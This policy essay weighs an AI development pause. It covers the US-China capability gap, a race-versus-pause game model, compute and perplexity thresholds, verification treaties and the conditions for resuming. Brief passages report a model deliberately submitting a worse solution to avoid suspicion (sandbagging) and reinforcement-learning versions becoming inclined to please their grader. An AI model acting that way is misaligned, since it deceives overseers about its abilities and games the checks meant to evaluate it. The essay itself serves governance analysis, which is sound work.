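How soon China would take the lead depends partly on how far behind it is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap for models whose weights anyone can download. For each model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released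 the weights on 4 November, and grew only because 29 more days passed. The calculation leaves out private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

The same model can look quite different on different tests. In October, She Zongming (佘, 2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, and expected its release to cut the gap between the best open and closed models to three points. Artificial Analysis then added real software engineering, scientific tasks and more unpublished questions to its index. Qi reports that Kimi now ranks twelfth, 18 points behind the leader. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and new American models have appeared since. Still, Chinese models may be further behind on difficult practical work than the older tests suggested.

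For cyberattacks, the research group Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on its cyber index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A model that far behind can still do damage. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

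On these figures, at its present pace, China would reach today's public American frontier in roughly three to seven months and then pass it. An American pause would delay the world's most capable models by about that long, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for alignment research.

### Whether China would slow down too

However, China might not keep up its present pace if much of its progress comes from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the US slowed down. They separate China's own computing power, talent and data from what it gets from the US, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

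People who credit distillation for China's progress usually assume that it helps a developer catch up but not take the lead. If they are right, Chinese developers would slow down once they had caught up with a paused American industry, because they would have nothing better to copy. If China is three months behind and the US pauses for a year, China would end the year nine months ahead at its present pace. It would end four and a half months ahead if it advanced at half that pace after catching up, and level with the US if it depended entirely on distillation.

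The companies disagree about how much distillation matters. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling on an "industrial scale". In response to earlier suspicions about its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot credited its own innovations, such as a new training algorithm and a more efficient way to process long texts.

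She Zongming argues that K3.1 Pro is a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is good evidence that not all Chinese progress comes from distillation, but it doesn't show how much does. Moonshot might have collected useful outputs earlier or found a way around the defences. Anthropic, for its part, sells competing models and wants tighter export controls. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason for China's gains, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of distillation's share, so a legislator shouldn't count on China stalling.

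The American advantage in computing power is larger and easier to measure. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and thinks it is large enough to allow a slowdown. He estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If China put half its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left over as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

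This supports a slowdown better than a pause. If American companies stopped developing new models, they couldn't use their extra chips to speed up research. They could still run many more copies of their existing models, but that might not make up for those models being much worse. Parrack also warns that any lead is illusory if China can steal the models, and that American companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security.

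Bauschard agrees the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in AI would quickly bring military domination. To use AI-driven drones, a country also needs minerals, factories and trained units, and its advantage has to last long enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it would obey China. That is a little unfair, since Amodei discusses an alignment failure first and considers obedient weapons only as the alternative.

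Bauschard argues more convincingly that an overwhelming American lead might prompt China to attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects while it still could. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes similar outcomes in games where people played governments and companies. Even strong safety efforts often failed near the end because a state that was behind started a conflict. Players also tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the US, and AI companies as less responsible than either. These games are better evidence of what the players expected than of what governments would do.

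### When stopping is the selfish choice

If every leading state stopped, the pause could last as long as their agreement did. Critics usually say no such agreement could hold because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

To find out when this is true, Roussel and colleagues modeled two states that each either race or pause. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.) In the harshest version, the winner takes everything, so a state that wins safely scores 100 and one that loses safely scores 0. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it raced, but no such risk if it paused. If it loses control, both states suffer the catastrophe.

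Two equal rivals that make the same choice each win half the time. At the paper's lower uncertainty setting, a state that races against one that pauses wins about 82% of the time. If a catastrophe scores −100, the average score for racing against a pausing rival is 0.82 × (85 − 15), or about 57. The table gives a state's average score for each combination of choices at three possible catastrophe scores.

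| | Catastrophe scores −100 | Catastrophe scores −400 | Catastrophe scores −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| You race, your rival pauses | 57 | 20 | −53 |
| You pause, your rival races | 6 | −31 | −104 |
| Both race | 28 | −18 | −108 |

At −100 this is a prisoner's dilemma. You do better by racing whether your rival pauses (57 against 50) or races (28 against 6). Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and score 28 each, when you would have scored 50 each if you had both paused.

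When a catastrophe scores −400, you do better by pausing if your rival pauses and by racing if it races. Both sides would be content with a joint pause if each was confident that the other would keep to it. When a catastrophe scores −1,000, you do better by pausing whatever your rival does, though only slightly if it races. Pausing becomes the better response to a pausing rival at about −160, and to a racing rival at about −890.

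Stopping can be in a competitor's own interest if a catastrophe would harm the winner too. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the same research by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this with the race to build the atomic bomb. The bomb threatened its target, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it.

The scale puts losing safely at 0 and winning at 100, so whether extinction is worse than −160 depends on how bad losing safely would be. Most people would probably much rather live in a world dominated by a foreign power than die along with everyone they know, so they would put extinction far below −160. But a ruler who thought losing power was as bad as death might put extinction close to 0, and would race.

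### Testing the model's assumptions

The model gives both states the same view of the danger. If the US instead scores a catastrophe at −400 and China scores it at −100, China races whatever the US does. The best American response is then to race too, since racing scores −18 for the US and pausing scores −31. A joint pause is stable only if both governments are worried enough.

Governments could also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. If racing won 82% of the time against a pausing rival but carried only a 1% risk of catastrophe, a state would join a pause only if it scored a catastrophe below about −3,800. If the risk were 20%, the threshold would be about −94. Two governments that looked at the same evidence but chose risk estimates from opposite ends of the reasonable range could easily reach opposite decisions.

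Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the 2023 pause letter, polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. China signed the declaration, but most of the evidence concerns Western opinion and institutions. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a joint pause currently looks limited.

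Whether states would stop also depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the assumption that winning would bring a decisive advantage. If the loser still got 30% of what the winner got, the two thresholds would rise from −160 and −890 to about −80 and −590, so states would stop to avoid a less severe catastrophe. Bauschard's doubts about turning AI into military power also suggest a smaller advantage. But if AI research became fully automated, the advantage might be closer to that in the winner-takes-all version of the model.

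A lead makes the two states' interests diverge. Suppose the US would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice. The US would join China in a pause if a catastrophe scored below about −40, but China would join only if it scored below about −280. China would probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by racing. This complicates Amodei's plan to seek Chinese cooperation while using export controls to stay ahead, because a bigger American lead makes it safer for the US to pause but gives China more reason to race.

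The model's assumptions also favor pausing. It treats a pause as completely safe, and one of the two pausing states still wins the full prize. That is closer to careful development than to a halt, and nobody yet knows how to develop superintelligence safely. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, the first threshold would fall from −160 to about −270. The model also has only one round and two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

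Even so, the model is a counterexample to the claim that no self-interested state would ever stop. Racing is the selfish choice only if the prize is large enough and the danger small enough, and people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma assume both conditions hold.

### What governments have said and what they have promised

China's first official reaction to Amodei's slowdown plan was hostile. His September essay also asked the US not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the US wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Some of this was propaganda,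 and the ministry treated a businessman's essay as American policy, but Xiang identified the same difficulty that appears in the two-state model.

By November, some official Chinese writing expressed much more worry about AI. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is better evidence about Chinese beliefs than anything in Roussel and colleagues' paper. But it doesn't commit the government to anything, and a state that fears a technology may still want to have it first.

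Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

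An earlier summit, in September, had a more practical result, with the US announcing a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A warning about escaped agents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and using the channel might build some of the trust that a joint pause would need. But reporting accidents, however promptly, doesn't stop a government from building more capable models.

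Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will use its presidency of the G20, which includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is only a proposal, and G20 agreements are usually political declarations that no court can enforce. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

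None of these statements requires anyone to stop or delay a training run. A binding commitment would have to specify what work each state must stop, for how long, and what the others may do if it cheats. Without a way to check compliance, states could secretly violate the commitment, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

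## Designing a pause that can be checked and ended

The drafters of a binding pause must decide which work has to stop, what triggers the halt, who inspects, and what allows development to resume. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what even a slowdown would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to choose a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. Several groups have now published mechanisms detailed enough to criticise.

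### Which work has to stop

The pause Hendrycks wants would stop only the largest training runs, so companies could keep improving an existing model by training it further or giving it better tools. A law that stops training therefore has to count further training towards the original model's total. It also needs an exemption for retraining that repairs a fault, or it would block much of the safety work a pause is meant to make time for.

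Amodei would instead make companies wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. The delay would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping training, and researchers could keep using older models.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking the internal use of new models. Such a rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. But testing whether a model is safe requires running it, so the rule would need an exemption for tests, and those tests would need strict containment to prevent similar attacks.

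A rule that stops only the release of new models is the easiest to enforce, because releases are public, but it is also the weakest, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build a better one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that blocking releases gives companies a reason to keep their best models private, which would leave everyone else less aware of what AI can do. Amodei has changed his position on this. According to Lifland, the proposal in the November essay would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release, if officials followed a defined process.

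### How a compute threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its main attraction is that a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but finds out what the model can do only afterwards. California's SB 53 and the Future of Life Institute's model bill both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

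Such a figure can go out of date quickly. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this total includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post notes that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, a law covering only models above the threshold would have missed some of the models it was meant to catch.

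Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on this threshold alone, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

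The lower figure would go out of date too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a factor of about six. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years at the slower rate, or 1.3 years at the faster one.

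A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover more and more small developers. Without some limit on research as well, a compute threshold is more useful for deciding which companies must report their work and admit inspectors than for separating safe models from dangerous ones.

### Slowing the research itself

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a limit on the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what kind of chip. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether each one helps make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

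In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Capping that research at 15% would cut it by more than three-quarters and free the chips for customers or safety work. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", very fast progress driven by AI improving AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

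Sorting the jobs would be the hard part, since a company would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety work. Larsen and Dean would count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. That closes the loophole, but it also puts much alignment research under the cap.

The AI Futures Project, which published their proposal, has also modelled waiting periods like Amodei's. Anthropic has said it will experiment with a 14-day version.

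| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland warns that these figures are highly uncertain and come from the middle of wide distributions. The 14-day estimate assumes the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The longer one assumes a start in January 2027 and a rule that covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, and the real delay would probably be shorter.

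Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run has a much smaller effect. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but a company loses little by starting a run late if its researchers spend the six weeks finding a better way to do it.

On the harshest count of lives, a two-month delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point. That is a low bar, but two months is very little time for alignment research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more long-term benefits.

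### Waiting for evidence

A law could instead let development continue until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. This test would spare harmless work, and better algorithms wouldn't make it obsolete as they do a compute threshold. But developers get the result only after building the model. Some models may also hide what they can do, much as Claude Mythos Preview once deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion.

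Tests also become too easy as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. A test that is hard when Congress starts drafting a bill may therefore be easy by the time the bill passes. Ho and colleagues propose putting many benchmarks on a single numerical scale. A limit set on that scale could stay useful after any one test became too easy, provided someone kept adding harder tests.

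To make a safety case, a developer has to convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If they aren't persuaded, the developer has to halt development until it has answered their concerns. Applied honestly, this rule would stop frontier development today, as would any other strict requirement to prove safety.

Westover doubts that auditors would apply it honestly. They would have no agreed method and would face heavy pressure to approve, so companies might continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than the driver expects. Westover suggests alternatives that require no judgement about a particular model, such as a six-month waiting period or holding computing power for AI research to 10% of its level at the end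 of 2026, or even to zero.

Westover is probably right that a government already convinced of the danger shouldn't wait for auditors to agree. But fixed limits don't specify what a developer must show to continue. Ending a pause will require something like a safety case, even if a safety case is a poor basis for starting one.

### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction drives most progress in AI and that companies should compare their scores. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about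 two if the logarithm is natural, as is usual.

Developers would agree on a first limit and stay within it until they reached a stated milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

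Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit accounts for better algorithms as well as extra chips. But regulators would have trouble comparing perplexity across companies, because models read text in pieces called tokens and companies divide text differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models have each narrowed the next word to 16 equally likely candidates. A model that reads the word as one token has a perplexity of 16. A model that splits it into two tokens, with four equally likely options for each, has a perplexity of 4 and appears far more capable. Regulators could correct this by measuring uncertainty per character on the same text.

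Kaplan's objections are harder to answer. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In the o3 experiment, later versions from a reinforcement learning run were more inclined to please their grader. A perplexity limit could therefore encourage the training that most worries alignment researchers, unless regulators also limited reinforcement learning.

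### Who would do the checking

A company could evade almost any of these rules by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching, such as by obeying a waiting period in one data centre while breaking it in another. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore considers audited accounts of computing use necessary for nearly every kind of slowdown, including rules that don't mention computing power.

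Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That should be more convincing than a company's word, but Anthropic is granting this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. A statute could give evaluators a right to stay and let a regulator choose them.

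Private auditors wouldn't be enough for an international pause. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to rely on the word of an auditor from the other country, so each would want to inspect the other's chips itself.

### A treaty built around chips

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since written a much more detailed agreement.

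1. The US and China form an executive council and recruit other states, offering access to permitted AI infrastructure and, if necessary, threatening sanctions.
2. Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
3. Governments locate existing chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections. They also track new chips from the few factories that make them.
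4. Owners may keep computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, only at monitored sites. Inspectors there check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspections.
5. Members ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks, but exempt safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars. Governments interview researchers, and inspectors confirm that approved training runs use only permitted methods.
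6. If a state or company breaks the rules, members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to other ways of disrupting its project.

A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ at which training is forbidden. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same cluster could produce a model as capable as that four-year run would have produced in about five months. Scher and colleagues would therefore, reluctantly, restrict research.

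backslashN fears that Kaplan's disclosure undermines agreements of this kind, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to build dangerous models, or may be already. For the smallest clusters that is too pessimistic. Sixteen H100s would need about 40 years for even 10²⁵ operations. But somebody could hide a much larger cluster or link many small ones, and the fewer operations a dangerous model needs, the fewer chips inspectors can afford to miss.

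The treaty also concentrates on training, which may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments must control how people use it, which would require more invasive checks. They wrote in 2025 and hoped to stop development before that point. By Amodei's account, AI was already speeding up its own development in the summer of 2026. A treaty signed now would probably also have to restrict the use of existing models for AI research.

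### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project proposes a slowdown instead of a halt. Axios' *First look* reports that the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. The US and China would first agree to a verified slowdown, as part of a deal among all the major powers. AI companies would then disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Several companies in several countries would scale up slowly, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, so that power would be less concentrated.

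Scher and colleagues would suppress new algorithms, while the 2040 plan would make them public. According to backslashN, the plan would do this because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Kaplan's figures are therefore a bigger problem for the 2040 plan than for the treaty, because publishing algorithms becomes dangerous if small clusters can make good use of them. The monitored companies would also have to advance fast enough to stay ahead of any hidden ones, which limits how much development can slow.

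In return, the 2040 plan would give alignment researchers a steady supply of stronger models to study and would avoid having to restart an industry that has stopped. But somebody would still have to decide how fast development can safely go, using a science of risk assessment that barely exists.

Both groups accept that no such agreement is close, and suggest smaller steps. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and build up to the full treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think it may be better to start with American rules and then expand them into an international deal. That order would at least give the audits a trial before the international deal.

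### Whether a ban needs a surveillance state

Max Hodak's warning of a surveillance state, reported by Constantin, is currently an exaggeration when applied to chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, so inspectors could concentrate on data centres and ignore home computers. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and control exports of sensitive technology.

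The limits on research come closer to what Hodak fears. Ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments would have to interview these people, encourage their colleagues to report them, and use intelligence services to find out what they were working on.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, so they would give officials narrow authority, require transparency and divide control among several countries. They also argue that on the present course, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than inspectors would. That argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but everyone else would have to accept a definite loss of liberty to prevent a speculative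 one.

The objection also gets stronger with time, because if algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor ordinary computers even if it were possible. A long pause therefore needs either strict limits on research or increasing surveillance of computers. A pause of a year or two might need only data centre inspections and light restrictions on research.

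A government could cheat by hiding a data centre on a military base, much as the Soviet Union hid its weapons programme, though the electricity use and missing chips might reveal it. Inspections also can't stop a government from openly leaving the agreement. Because the chips would still exist, it might build a dangerous system before anyone could react. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the time needed to build one to a decade or more, but it would also take away the AI that people already use. Disrupting the project by force could start a war.

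### What would end the pause

Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. Whether the position is worse depends on what researchers achieve during the pause and on the rules for resuming.

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves. Experts would have to agree that the methods work, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. Development would then have to resume in a globally monitored project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but these would make an endless pause more likely, because no experiment can show that a society has dealt with unemployment.

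Even the technical conditions are too vague to apply. A law would have to specify whose agreement counts and how many must agree. Pachocki's milestone, a working successor to today's reasoning monitors, is easier to turn into a test. One team could secretly train faults into a set of models, and another could try to find them. If the second team found every fault in 300 independent trials, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar faults.

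Such a test would provide little evidence about faults nobody had thought of, or about much more capable models. Permission to resume should therefore cover one small step, perhaps a threefold increase in training operations, after which the testers would start again.

Companies shouldn't certify the result, because they would profit from restarting, and neither should campaigners who want a permanent ban, because they have the opposite bias. A panel of scientists with no financial stake could judge whether researchers had met the conditions. The panel would probably be divided, as the researchers in the trial by Baig and colleagues were, so the law would have to set the required majority beforehand. Elected officials should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

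A treaty's voting rule could determine how long the pause lasts. If the US and China both had to agree to restart, either could prolong the pause for as long as it wanted. If either could restart alone, the pause would end as soon as one of them wanted to.

A pause that continues until somebody votes to end it may never end, because officials risk more blame for a disaster than for a delay. But companies can wait out a pause with a fixed end date, like the six months proposed in 2023.

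A legislature could reduce both dangers by making the pause expire each year unless legislators vote to renew it, after the panel reports publicly on what researchers have achieved. A deadlocked Congress might then let the pause lapse while the danger remained, so the law should provide that a lapse permits only the next small step. The law should also fund the alignment research and give the researchers access to frontier models and chips.
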